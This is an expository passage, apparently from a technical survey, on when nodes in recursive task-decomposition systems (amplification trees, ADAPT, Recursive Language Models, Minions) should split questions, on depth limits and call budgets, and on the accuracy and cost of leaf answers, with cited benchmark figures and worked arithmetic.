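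### Does a 45% success rate mark the limit?

Kim and colleagues, whose figures on error growth appeared earlier, looked for a more general rule. They compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system in 260 combinations of model, system and task. They estimated that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to make the results worse.

The inequality for one node also predicts a ceiling, since splitting can win only if c is greater than a. But it gives no reason to expect the same limit everywhere, because c depends on how well a task divides into parts. Four of the six tasks in the study show how much this varies:

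| Task | Average success of a single agent | Relative change with several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |

Single agents had almost the same success rate in web browsing and financial analysis, on the same side of 45%, but only financial analysis gained much from using multiple agents. In office work, one multi-agent system improved on the single agent even though the single agent's average was well above 45%. A node that decided whether to split a question using only its own success rate would therefore often choose wrongly.

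Kim and colleagues did better with a model that also used measurements of the task and of how the agents worked together. It picked the best of the five systems for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, although it explained only 37% of the variation in success rates. Choosing between systems is apparently easier than predicting how well each will do. The equivalent for amplification would be to test splitting and direct answers on many questions of each kind, then have each node use the method that did better on its kind of question. The node would still have to recognise which kind of question it has.

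*PACE* (2026) raises a further doubt about the 45%. Existing studies measured high and low success rates on different benchmarks, so the effect of an agent's accuracy is mixed up with the effects of the subject and the model family. If financial analysis is both hard for a single agent and easy to divide, its large gain doesn't show that a low success rate caused it.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the rule separately in customer service and found little use for it. The single agent was the better choice at every level of ability measured, at a fraction of the cost. The customer reveals information turn by turn, so the system can't split the task in advance. These results held when one particular AI model played the customer. When a different model did, a tie in a case close to the 45% line became a 10-point gain for the multi-agent system, so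 even the customer's behaviour can change which system does better. The multi-agent system's planner also couldn't see the descriptions of the tools it was planning for, and it might have done better with that information.

### Trying first

Sometimes no prediction could work because the difficulty isn't in the question. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADAPT*, use the example of a robot that has to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. The mug may be on the counter or at the back of an obscure cabinet, and the robot can't tell which from the instruction. Their method therefore attempts every task before it considers splitting it:

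1. An "executor" model tries the whole task. It takes one action at a time, reads the result and chooses the next, up to a limit of 15 or 20 actions.
2. The executor reports "task completed" or "task failed". The method relies on this report and doesn't ask the environment whether the task really succeeded.
3. After a failure, a "planner" model writes a short plan, usually of three to five steps. It joins the steps with AND if all of them must succeed, or with OR if one is enough.
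4. Each step goes back to the start as a task of its own. The executor tries it, and the planner splits it if the attempt fails.
5. The method combines the reports according to the ANDs and ORs. A task beyond the maximum depth counts as failed, without an attempt.

The plan for the mug is to find one AND clean it AND put it on the desk. If the robot can't find a mug, only that step needs a new plan, which might be to search the countertop OR the cabinet OR the drawer.

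Prasad and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks in text form, WebShop is a simulated online shop, and TextCraft, which they built, is a text game about crafting Minecraft items. The comparison includes Reflexion, which retries the whole task using written notes on what went wrong before.

| Method | When it splits | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
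|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | Never | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Executor, best of several trials | Never | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
| Reflexion | Never | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
| Plan-and-Execute | Once, before any attempt | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| ADAPT | After a failed attempt | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

Planning before any attempt did much worse than planning after a failure, and in WebShop it did worse than not planning at all. Extra attempts alone don't explain ADAPT's lead, since it used about as many model calls as repeated trials and Reflexion did. Each figure comes from a single run, and the WebShop test had only 100 shopping requests, so small differences are weak evidence.

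They also varied the maximum depth. They count the original task as level 1, so a limit of 1 allows no splitting, 2 allows one level of splitting, and 3 allows two. On smaller development sets, the success rate on all three tasks rose each time the limit was raised, from 1 to 2 and then to 3. Overall, it rose from 38.4% to 58.3% in ALFWorld and from 27.5% to 47.5% in WebShop. TextCraft needed a limit of 4 in the main test because some of its recipes have four levels.

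ADAPT adjusted to difficulty without estimating it. On TextCraft recipes with two levels of crafting, it succeeded 78.2% of the time, and its successful runs used an average of 1.9 levels of decomposition. On recipes with three levels, it succeeded 38.7% of the time, and its successful runs used an average of 2.8. It also adjusted to the executor's ability. When Prasad and colleagues gave the executor only examples of basic skills in ALFWorld, the executor completed 3.3% of the tasks alone and 41.7% with ADAPT.

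The later study by Kim and colleagues allows an indirect comparison, because one of its tasks also involved crafting Minecraft items. On that task, all of its multi-agent systems did far worse than a single agent. In one example, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting the item. The centralised system assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although the first two jobs were unnecessary. Under ADAPT's rule, the executor would have finished the wall and the planner would never have run. The losses are therefore evidence against splitting tasks that the model can already do, and much weaker evidence against splitting after a failure.

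### When the node does not notice that it failed

Trying first works only if the model recognises its failures. In ALFWorld and TextCraft, GPT-3.5 overestimated its success rate only slightly, probably because success there is easy to check, since an item is either in the inventory or not. In WebShop, where a product can partly match a request, it overestimated its success rate by more than 30 percentage points. If its true success rate was close to the 44% in the main test, it must have reported more than half of its failures as successes. ADAPT did not split those tasks, although splitting might have led to success.

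Ordinary questions are more like WebShop than like an inventory. A wrong answer to a question about economic policy looks much like a right one, and no environment reports an error. Noticing a failure then means having low confidence in a completed answer, so this rule has the calibration problems described in the previous section. Prasad and colleagues suggest that extending their method to question answering may require better self-evaluation by models or a separate checker.

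The study of stopping rules by Kieback and colleagues shows how much it would help to detect wrong answers perfectly. An ideal rule that stopped at the first correct answer would have scored 65.3 with 1.61 calls, compared with 57.4 and 3.13 calls for the rule they proposed. It would also have scored higher than always reading all five paragraphs, because a later paragraph can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

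### What prediction and trial cost

Suppose that an attempt takes A calls, a prediction takes e calls, and attempts fail on a share h of the questions. If the node never misjudges, both methods split the same questions and get the same answers. Trying first wastes A calls on each failed attempt, or h·A per question on average, while predicting takes e calls for every question. Prediction is therefore cheaper only if

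e < h·A

When a direct answer takes one call and predicting whether it will fail takes another call to the same model, the prediction can't save computation, because it avoids at most one call. The node might as well use that call to attempt an answer. Prediction is worthwhile when a much smaller model can do it or when attempts are long. If an attempt takes 20 actions and each needs one call, a one-call prediction uses less computation on average if more than 5% of attempts would fail and it identifies them all.

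Mistakes change the comparison between predicting difficulty and trying first. Suppose a direct answer would get 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and splitting a question in two takes four calls and gives the right answer 85% of the time in both groups. Suppose also that the predictors misjudge 20% of each group, and that a node that tries first never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one.

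| Policy | Right answers | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything directly | 60 | 100 |
| Split everything | 85 | 400 |
| Predict with a very small classifier | 85 | 232, plus the classifier |
| Predict with a call to the same model | 85 | 332 |
| Try first, notice every failure | 94 | 260 |
| Try first, notice half the failures | 77 | 180 |

Trying first gives the best result if the node notices every failure, but a poor one if it notices only half. GPT-3.5 seems to have noticed at most half of its failures in WebShop. With these numbers, trying first gets more right answers than the classifier if the node notices more than about 75% of its failures. Between about 75% and 83%, it also uses slightly fewer calls.

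Failed attempts add only a limited fraction to the total number of calls, even in a deep tree. Every node that splits has first made one failed attempt, but it also needs a call to write its subquestions, a call to combine the answers, and the calls made by its children. A tree that splits in two at each of three levels takes 22 calls without any failed attempts and 29 with them. In general, if an attempt takes one call and each split produces b subquestions, trying first increases the total by a fraction less than 1/(b + 1), which is under a third for splits into two and under a quarter for splits into three.

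A node can avoid some of this waste by skipping attempts that are very unlikely to succeed. An attempt takes A calls and, if it works, saves the S calls a split would take. Counting only calls, it is worth making if its chance of success is above A/S. If an attempt takes one call and a split takes four, that threshold is 25%. A rough prediction of success is enough to apply this rule. In TextCraft, the executor alone succeeded on 26.9% of two-level recipes but only 1.8% of three-level ones. With those call counts, a node that could count a recipe's levels should attempt two-level recipes and split three-level ones immediately.

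## What does a fixed depth limit do to cost and quality?

A depth limit is the simplest stopping rule, because a node needs only a counter to apply it. In Ought's *Recursive amplification*, a short tutorial with working code, the function that answers a question also takes a number called depth. If depth is above 0, a language model writes subquestions, and the function calls itself on each of them with depth lowered by one. The model then answers the original question given the subquestions and their answers. At depth 0, the model answers from the question alone.

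The depth limit is the only stopping rule in this recipe, so a node above the bottom always splits, even if the model could answer its question directly.

### What each level costs and gains

If every node splits into b subquestions down to a depth of D, the number of nodes is

1 + b + b² + … + b^D = (b^(D+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

Each node above the bottom level takes two calls, and each node at the bottom takes one. With three subquestions per split, a depth limit of 1 takes 5 calls, 2 takes 17, 3 takes 53 and 4 takes 161. At a limit of 4, the bottom level has 81 of the 121 nodes and makes just over half the calls. Waiting time grows far more slowly because Ought's code sends out all of a node's subquestions at once. With a limit of D, only 2D + 1 calls must run in sequence, so the 161 calls take about as long as nine sequential ones.

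The effect on quality depends on how quickly the questions get easier with each level. In the two-level example used earlier, every split produces two subquestions, and a node does its own work correctly 98% of the time. A direct answer is correct with probability 0.50 at the root, 0.70 one level down and 0.98 two levels down. Suppose this probability rises to 0.99 at the third level and 1 at the fourth.

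| Depth limit | Calls | Chance that the root's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 22 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 46 | 0.74 |

With a limit of 1, the leaves still get questions that are too hard for them. Beyond 2, the leaves can improve only a little, and each extra level adds splits that can go wrong. In this example, setting the limit one level too low loses 39 points, while setting it one level too high loses 7 points and more than doubles the number of calls.

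The best limit also differs between questions. If the model answers some other question correctly 98% of the time, sending that question through the same two levels lowers accuracy to 94%, even if every leaf answer is correct. The best depth can also vary within a single question. In the tree for 384 × 19, the leaves lie at depths 2, 3 and 4. A limit of 2 would make a node answer 80 × 19 directly, while a rule that always splits down to depth 4 would break up 300 × 10, which the model can already answer.

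Most of this waste disappears if the limit is only a ceiling and nodes may stop sooner. Ought suggests, as an exercise, letting the model decide whether to answer or ask another subquestion, and seeing how deep it goes without a limit. Raising the ceiling then hurts only when nodes split questions they should have answered. Prasad and colleagues tested higher ceilings in ADAPT, where nodes split only after a failed attempt, and success rose with each increase, up to two levels of splitting.

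A fixed depth limit forces some nodes to answer questions they would otherwise split, and their parents can't distinguish a forced answer from a confident one. A node at the limit should therefore mark its answer as forced, so that its parent can give it less weight.

### Sharing out a budget of calls

A call budget directly limits the total number of calls. In the version Ought describes, the whole tree gets n calls, and a node that asks a subquestion decides how much of its own budget the answer may use. The answer comes back with a count of the calls it used, and the parent deducts only those and keeps the rest for later subquestions. Christiano had used this method in his implementation of ALBA, an earlier scheme of his.

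A call budget lets the tree go deeper on harder subquestions. With three subquestions per split, replacing a direct answer with a split adds four calls, so 17 calls allow four splits. Under Ought's fixed depth limit of 2, the four splits are at the root and its three children. With a budget of 17 calls, the root reserves two for itself. If its first two subquestions are easy and take one call each, 13 calls remain for the third, enough for three more splits, which can reach depth 4.

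The recursion always ends because a node that splits keeps some of its calls and passes on only the rest. A node with one call left has to answer directly.

A node must divide its calls among subquestions before it knows how hard each one is. If it gives the first subquestion too many, the third may get only one. It can ask them all at once with equal shares, but then any unused calls come back too late to help the others. For trees in which answers can be revised, Ought suggests giving each subquestion a small budget at first and raising it later. Raising the budget marks the old answer as out of date, so a worker returns to it.

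### Ten levels of people

A tree with a depth limit can still require a lot of work. cousin_it described one to Christiano with ten levels, in which each person works for one day and can ask ten queries. The whole tree takes 1.1 billion person-days, and removing one level would cut that to 111 million. The work takes ten days if everyone sends all ten queries at once, but three million years if everyone waits for each answer before asking the next question.

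Christiano guessed that this might lead from no calculus to general relativity, though he said it depended on the human. cousin_it doubted it, because one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. He asked Christiano to describe the typical days of people at each level, but the thread contains no reply.

More depth would do little to answer this objection. Extra levels add people, but each person still has only one day. Nine tenths of them are on the lowest level and have nobody to ask. The person at the top has one day to read up to ten answers and write the final one, and may not know the mathematics those answers use.

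The estimate also assumed pointers, which are labels that let a person pass on stored data without reading it. Ought argues that with pointers, the tree could carry out any computation, because each person would only have to perform one step of a simple machine, without understanding the whole. But somebody would still have to work out which computation leads to general relativity, and it is unclear whether people could do that by splitting the work into one-day pieces.

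Rafael Harth had a similar doubt about HCH with no depth limit. He thought it unclear whether any human's copies, with an hour each, would answer questions at a superintelligent level. He thought the answer depended on some version of the "Factored Cognition" hypothesis, the idea that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small, separate pieces of thinking.

### Why a good threshold still needs a limit

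If nodes stop when they are confident enough, the size of the tree depends on how often they are not. Suppose that every node, whatever its depth, splits with probability p into b subquestions. On average it then has p·b children, and each child starts a tree of the same average size M as its parent. So

M = 1 + p·b·M, which gives M = 1/(1 − p·b)

as long as p·b is below 1. With b = 3 and p = 0.3, the average tree has 10 nodes. With p = 0.4, each node has 1.2 children on average, every level is larger than the one before, and the average has no finite value. About 82% of such trees still end on their own, but the other 18% grow forever.

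Even a perfectly calibrated confidence threshold doesn't prevent the change at p = 1/3, because the share of nodes confident enough to stop depends on the questions. If 30% of subquestions fall below the threshold in testing but 40% do in a harder batch, a system that averaged 10 nodes in testing can run without end on the harder batch.

A ceiling of depth 10 holds the average for p = 0.4 to

(1.2¹¹ − 1)/0.2 ≈ 32 nodes

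The depth limit of 10 also lowers the average number of nodes per tree for p = 0.3 from 10 to 6.9. Only about 3% of those trees would have grown deeper than the limit, but the nodes beyond it make up nearly a third of the total. The average therefore depends heavily on rare, deep trees, even when p is low enough for every tree to end.

In a well-designed tree, the probability p that a node splits should fall with depth, because subquestions get easier. If p is 0.8 at the root and drops by 0.2 with each level, and each split produces three subquestions, the tree has 16 nodes on average and always ends by depth 4, even without a depth limit. The limit protects against questions that don't get easier, or a model that never becomes confident. If the model never becomes confident, a limit of 10 gives little protection, since a tree that splits in three at every node down to that depth has 88,573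 nodes. A call budget caps the total directly, so it makes sense to use both.

### Recursive Language Models

Some of the most direct measurements of depth limits come from *Recursive Language Models*, which presents a method for handling texts too long for a model to read at once. The method stores the text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model little more than the text's length and opening. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, and this code can call a model on each part, often inside a loop. The model reads the results and writes more code until it sets a final answer.

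With a depth limit of 0, the model can run code but can't call other models. With a limit of 1, it can call ordinary models that answer directly. With a limit of 2 or more, each called model gets its own Python session and can make further calls. The model may use less depth than the limit allows.

The tests used GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls, and the open model Qwen3-Coder. CodeQA contains questions about collections of computer code, and BrowseComp-Plus contains questions whose answers are scattered across 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every line of a long list and combine the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to do this for nearly every pair of lines.

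| Model and task | Limit 0 | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
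| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

For GPT-5, adding a second and third level of recursion clearly helped only on OOLONG-Pairs, a set of 20 questions. When the depth limit rose from 1 to 3, Qwen3-Coder lost 12 points on CodeQA, 16 on OOLONG and 2 on OOLONG-Pairs, but gained 24 on BrowseComp-Plus. The paper attributes Qwen3-Coder's lower average at greater depth to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder made many more mistakes in its code than GPT-5, and with deeper recursion the models it calls also write code and make the same kind of mistake.

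Costs rose less with depth than the formula for a full tree would suggest. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 averaged $0.33 per question at a limit of 1 and $0.39 at a limit of 3. But costs varied widely between runs. On OOLONG with a limit of 2, the average was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. With one level of calls, the median run was cheaper than the median run of the model alone, but the average was higher because of a few runs in which the model had difficulty finding an answer. In the random trees above, too, most runs are small and a few are very large.

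A depth limit also doesn't restrict breadth. A loop can call a model on every line of a text, and all of those calls are at depth 1. Qwen3-Coder did this on basic tasks, making thousands of calls until the developers added a warning to its prompt.

### A reproduction with twenty questions per test

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of the tests with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and added a depth limit of 2. The tests were OOLONG and a simple retrieval task in which the model must find a particular phrase or number in a long, irrelevant text.

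| Model and task | Model alone | Limit 1 | Limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, retrieval | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Kimi K2, retrieval | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

Wang highlights that DeepSeek's retrieval accuracy fell from 100% when the model worked alone to 70% with a depth limit of 2, while the time per question rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. With a limit of 1, DeepSeek got 85% right and took 89.3 seconds. The first level therefore accounts for half of the lost accuracy and made the system about 25 times slower, and the second made it about four times slower again.

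Some of that loss may come from having to read the text through code rather than from recursion. The model alone had the text in its prompt, while the recursive versions had to use code to reach it. Wang didn't test the Python session without recursive calls, which would have separated the two effects. *Recursive Language Models* includes that test for GPT-5 on OOLONG. The score fell from 44 for the model alone to 36 with the session, and rose to 56 only when the model could also make recursive calls.

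The other striking result, DeepSeek's rise from 0.0% to 42.1% on OOLONG, is weaker evidence than it looks because the 0.0% reflects formatting. According to Wang's notes on the project, DeepSeek on its own had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of the short form the test required. A scoring program that could read those explanations might have shown a much smaller gain, or even a loss like Kimi's.

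Each figure comes from one run of 20 questions, as Wang acknowledges. DeepSeek answered 20, 17 and 14 of the retrieval questions correctly. The total loss of six is probably more than chance, but the drop from 17 to 14 could easily be chance. On OOLONG, DeepSeek's fall from 42.1% to 33.7% amounts to less than two questions.

In the logs, DeepSeek with a depth limit of 2 was asked for the "special magic numbers" in a text. It ignored the text and answered from its training with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. On an OOLONG question, it spent more than 12 minutes working through its steps and checking answers it already had. The depth limit kept the tree shallow but gave nodes no way to detect that they were finished. Wang blames this lack of a stopping mechanism, and a confidence threshold inside each call might have helped.

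### Later tests of deeper trees

In *Recursive Language Models on Commodity Hardware*, Patel (2026) reports reproducing the basic method on a laptop with a 2-billion-parameter model. Two other studies from 2026 allow more than one level of delegation, and their results differ.

In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues trained small models to call copies of themselves. In one test, the model crafts items from invented recipes, and some ingredients need recipes of their own. Training used recipes with four to six levels and limited recursion to depth 6. On recipes with seven to nine levels, with the depth limit raised to 12, the recursive model succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 20% for a single agent trained on the same recipes.

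The depth the model used depended on the task. In crafting, it rose with the number of levels in the recipe and passed 6 on the hardest recipes. On questions about long transcripts, where splitting the text once is enough, nearly all successful runs stopped at depth 1 although the limit was 2. On web research, where the limit was 4, the model used an average depth of 2.9 on questions the single agent could also answer and 4 on those only the recursive model answered. Since the second average equals the limit, a higher limit might have led to more right answers.

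Whether depth saves time depends on how many calls can run at once. On the hardest recipes that both systems solved, the recursive model took more steps than the single agent (694 versus 252) but finished sooner (73 seconds versus 180). Across the crafting tasks, 84% of the recursive model's calls ran in parallel. In web research, fewer than 2% did, because each search usually depended on the one before, and the recursive model took 233 seconds compared with 13 for the single agent.

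Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, varied the ceiling itself, using the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their system hands part of a task to another agent when it predicts that this part hangs on the rest by a single link. With at most four agents in total, the scores were:

| Test | Ceiling 1 | Ceiling 2 | Ceiling 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks (AgentIF-OneDay) | 71.80 | 66.39 | 63.17 |
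| Research reports (Deep Research Bench II) | 55.23 | 54.88 | 52.21 |

Raising the depth limit from 1 to 2 lowered scores on both tests with three, four, five or six agents. It also usually increased the number of tokens the agents read.

The cap on agents makes this a hard test for depth. With four agents, including the one at the top, a tree can reach depth 3 only as a chain in which each agent but the last has one helper. Greater depth therefore rearranged the same workers and left fewer reporting directly to the top. Adding workers didn't help either, since scores were lower with five or six agents than with four. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain this. An everyday task had on average 2.8 places where it could be split cleanly, which suits three or four parts on one level.

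Deeper trees worked for crafting recipes, which have nested levels. A designer who knows that a kind of task has seven levels can base the depth limit on that number. For ordinary questions, the designer needs to test the same model on the same kind of question at several depth limits, as Yuan and colleagues did.

### What depth makes possible

In theory, a fixed depth limit greatly reduces the range of problems that recursion can solve. Yang and colleagues compare recursion with methods that do all their work in a single running text, for example by summarising it whenever it grows too long. They prove that if every context has the same maximum length, up to a constant factor, recursion with any fixed depth limit can solve no more than the best of these methods. With no depth limit, recursion can solve any problem that a computer can solve in time exponential in that length.

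A fixed depth limit restricts how much the system can store at once. With a limit of 5, at most six contexts are open at once, because each waits for the one below it. A single text six times as long could hold all of them. If depth can grow with the problem, there is no fixed limit on how much the waiting contexts can hold, even though the model reads only one at a time. Deciding who can force a win in a generalised form of Go, for example, takes exponential time. Computer scientists widely believe, but haven't proved, that shallow recursion can't solve such problems with a context of reasonable length.

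This is consistent with the experiments because the proofs assume that the model carries out every step without error. Real models make errors, and a deeper tree gives them more chances to make one. The depth in the proofs may also be exponential in the length of the context. If each call in a chain of just 1,000 nested calls works 99.9% of the time, the whole chain works about 37% of the time.

The theorem also doesn't show whether a limit of 2 is better than a limit of 1. Both are fixed limits, as is 12, so every system tested above belongs to the weaker class. Extra levels within that class may still help in practice by giving each call a shorter text and an easier question, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Yang and colleagues add that recursion doesn't let a call skip text it has to read. In retrieval, where the only problem is finding the right passage, depth has no advantage even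 in theory, which fits Wang's results.

In their own experiments, they trained small models from scratch to reproduce an exact search of Go positions on a 4 × 4 board. One model used recursive calls, and the other kept its work in a single text and erased what it no longer needed. On positions like those in training, the recursive model reproduced the whole search 91.8% of the time and the other model 71.0%. On positions that needed longer searches than any in training, they succeeded 38.5% and 5.6% of the time. The recursive model held up much better on these longer searches, but it still got most of them wrong, even though it was trained on perfect examples of this one task.

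## Who answers at the bottom, and how good must those answers be?

A depth limit fixes where a tree ends but not who answers there. The answer at a leaf can come from a lookup, a person with a few minutes to spare, a small and cheap model or, in IDA, the current distilled model. These sources differ in price, in the mistakes they make and in the reasons for trusting them.

### Looked-up facts

A look-up takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time. A person can check the source once and rely on it for every later question. A look-up fails when the source is wrong, out of date, or doesn't quite answer the node's question. Ought thinks queries to Google or Wikipedia are probably acceptable when the information changes slowly compared with the time the tree takes to run.

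A tree can also build up its own store of answers. Ought suggests saving every worker's response and reusing it when the same input comes up again. With pointers, one saved response can cover many inputs, because if a worker chose her next step without opening a pointer, her choice holds whatever the pointer contains.

*HaReCAP* (2026) adds such a store to ReCAP, the planner that splits tasks until they match an allowed action. Many of ReCAP's leaf tasks, such as picking up a piece of bread from a table, are already worded almost like actions, but ReCAP still calls a model to finish the wording. HaReCAP first searches a library of leaf actions from earlier successful runs, which returns nothing if no action fits. A bad entry in any such store repeats its error in every branch that uses it.

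### A person with fifteen minutes

Ought's human workers have fifteen minutes each. A tree of depth 3 that splits each question into three has 40 nodes, so giving each node one session takes ten hours of work, nearly seven of them at the leaves. In fifteen minutes, a worker can multiply two numbers or judge a page of text, but she can't read a book and explain why a character acted as he did, which is one of the tasks Ought wants the whole tree to solve. She also sees only her own question, so she may misunderstand what the node above her needs.

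The best reason to pay people to answer the questions at the bottom is that some of those answers can't be looked up. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system, where somebody has to decide how much a cost today matters compared with one in twenty years. Amplification is meant to extend human judgment, and a person answering a small question provides that judgment directly.

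### The five tasks of 2018

The original amplification experiment by Christiano and colleagues had two sources of answers at the bottom of the tree, looked-up facts and the model being trained. In each of the five tasks, the model received data, such as a network of links, and answered questions about it. A hand-written algorithm took the place of the human expert and showed how to split the questions.

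| Task | Question | Facts available by look-up | How the question splits | Queries to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does item x end up after k rounds of the same shuffle? | Where one round sends an item | Do half the rounds, then half again, plus one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of variable x? | The definition of x; the value of f for two given inputs | Find the values of the variables in the definition, then look up f | 6,000 |
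| Union find | What label does the group containing x have? | A random neighbour of x; whether two points are linked; the label of x, if it has one | Find a point on the way to a labelled one and ask for its group's label | 20,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | The value of f for one input | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
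| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | A random neighbour of x; whether x links to y | Find the first point on the path, then ask how far it is from there | 24,000 |

Christiano and colleagues call the look-ups primitive questions. The expert gets the correct answers to them immediately, without asking the model, and facts about the data enter the answers produced by splitting only through these questions.

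Four processes run at the same time during training. The expert answers sampled questions with the model's help, and the system records each subquestion and final answer. A second model learns from these records to imitate the expert. This imitation expert answers many more questions, again with the model's help, and the model trains on the results. Each answer involves only one split, because the model answers each non-primitive subquestion in a single call.

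The splitting rule returns "?" when the subanswers are inconsistent or inconclusive. To find the distance from x to y, for example, it queries the model for the first point on the path and then looks up whether that point is next to x. If it isn't, the rule returns "?".

Training starts with data of size 8. Whenever the model predicts its training answers with at least 85% accuracy, the size goes up by one, to a maximum of 64. Christiano and colleagues leave "?" answers out of the accuracy score because a model can easily learn to predict them without learning the task. The score compares the model's answers with those reached by splitting, not with the correct answers, so a model that copied a mistake would also pass.

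The method solved all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower than supervised learning on correct answers. It used about twice as much computation per question because the system had to produce its own training answers. But the expert had to answer at most 24,000 queries, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of solved examples. Christiano and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't show whether people can split interesting real questions, or whether a model could learn such messy splits.

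### How questions stop needing a split

In the shuffle task, the base case moves up as the model learns. Questions about two or three rounds need only look-ups, so the expert gets them right almost from the start, and the model learns to copy the answers. The expert can then answer a question about six rounds by asking the model about three rounds, twice. Once the model has learned four to seven rounds, it can help with eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. A full tree for 63 rounds would contain 63 look-ups, but the trained model answers in one call.

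Accuracy falls a little with each level. Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy on the shuffle task by depth of recursion and found that the amplified system at depth d + 1 was slightly less accurate than the model at depth d. The amplified system needs several right answers from that model to get one right answer. The model at depth d + 1 is less accurate still, because it learns by imitating the amplified system.

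Suppose the model answers 99.5% of the lowest-level questions correctly, each higher-level answer needs two correct answers from the level below, and distillation loses another 0.5% each time. The model's accuracy on the five levels, from lowest to highest, is then 99.5%, 98.5%, 96.6%, 92.8% and 85.6%. Distillation removes the calls from the tree but keeps the errors those calls would have made. In practice, the lower levels keep improving while the upper ones learn from them, which is probably why the final results came so close to supervised learning.

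A distilled model used as a leaf needs only one call per answer, and a designer can check any of its answers by running the split it was trained to replace. The model's confidence, if calibrated, may show which answers need checking. The model is most likely to fail on questions unlike those it trained on. Christiano and colleagues warn that training has to cover every subquestion that will come up in the tree as well as the questions people care about.

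### What a weak leaf saves and loses

In the tree of depth 3 where each split produces three subquestions, 27 of the 40 nodes are leaves. If every node would otherwise cost the same, using a model at a tenth of the price for the leaves saves 61% of the total. If each node that splits takes two calls, the leaves account for 27 of 53 calls and the saving is 46%. The saving will be larger if the leaves do most of the reading.

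If every leaf has to be right, small differences in leaf accuracy have a large effect on accuracy at the root. Suppose a tree has 27 leaves, the combining steps are perfect, and errors are independent. The root is then right 0.99²⁷ ≈ 76% of the time if each leaf is right 99% of the time, but only 25% of the time if each leaf is right 95% of the time.

The strong tree is the better choice at any price where either tree is worth running. Let k again be the price of a strong call as a fraction of the value of a right answer. The strong tree is worth 0.76 − 53k, and the tree with weaker leaves is worth 0.25 − 28.7k. The weaker leaves come out ahead only when k is above 0.021, where both values are negative. Voting among three weaker leaves would change this, but only if their errors were close to independent.

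Weak leaves do much better when the tree doesn't need all of them. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, a large commercial model of the time, to direct small models that can run on a laptop in answering questions about long financial reports, health records and scientific papers. Without reading the document, GPT-4o writes code that cuts it into chunks and pairs each chunk with a short instruction, such as to extract the total revenue for 2015. A small model works through the pairs, and GPT-4o reads the replies and either answers or starts another round.

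| Model at the leaves | Accuracy working alone | Accuracy under GPT-4o | Cloud cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 70.9% | $0.042 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 21.3% | 66.2% | $0.052 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 14.0% | 67.6% | $0.039 |
| None (GPT-4o reads everything) | – | 72.4% | $0.233 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, the system kept 98% of GPT-4o's accuracy at 18% of its cost, counting the laptop's hardware and electricity as free. The 1-billion-parameter models were too weak and kept only about half of GPT-4o's accuracy. The smaller Llama also led to a higher cloud bill than the larger one. Less capable leaves tend to send more text up for the expensive model to read, so a cheaper leaf can raise the cost of the node above it.

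Narayan and colleagues also measured what makes a question small enough for such a leaf to answer. Splitting instructions with several parts into separate requests raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model by 56 points. Lengthening the text from under 1,000 tokens to over 65,000 lowered accuracy by 13%, even on simple extraction. Increasing the number of instructions per round to 16 helped, though it doubled the amount GPT-4o had to read. Going beyond 16 hurt.

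*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses the leaf model's ability to decide when to stop splitting. The system checks whether a conversation or an AI agent's record of its actions complies with a written policy. It first gives a weak model the whole policy as one question. Where the weak model answers unreliably, stronger models reword the question or split it, so a weaker leaf model ends up with more and smaller questions. The stronger models also write ordinary code to combine the answers, and exact look-ups handle counts and pick out passages.

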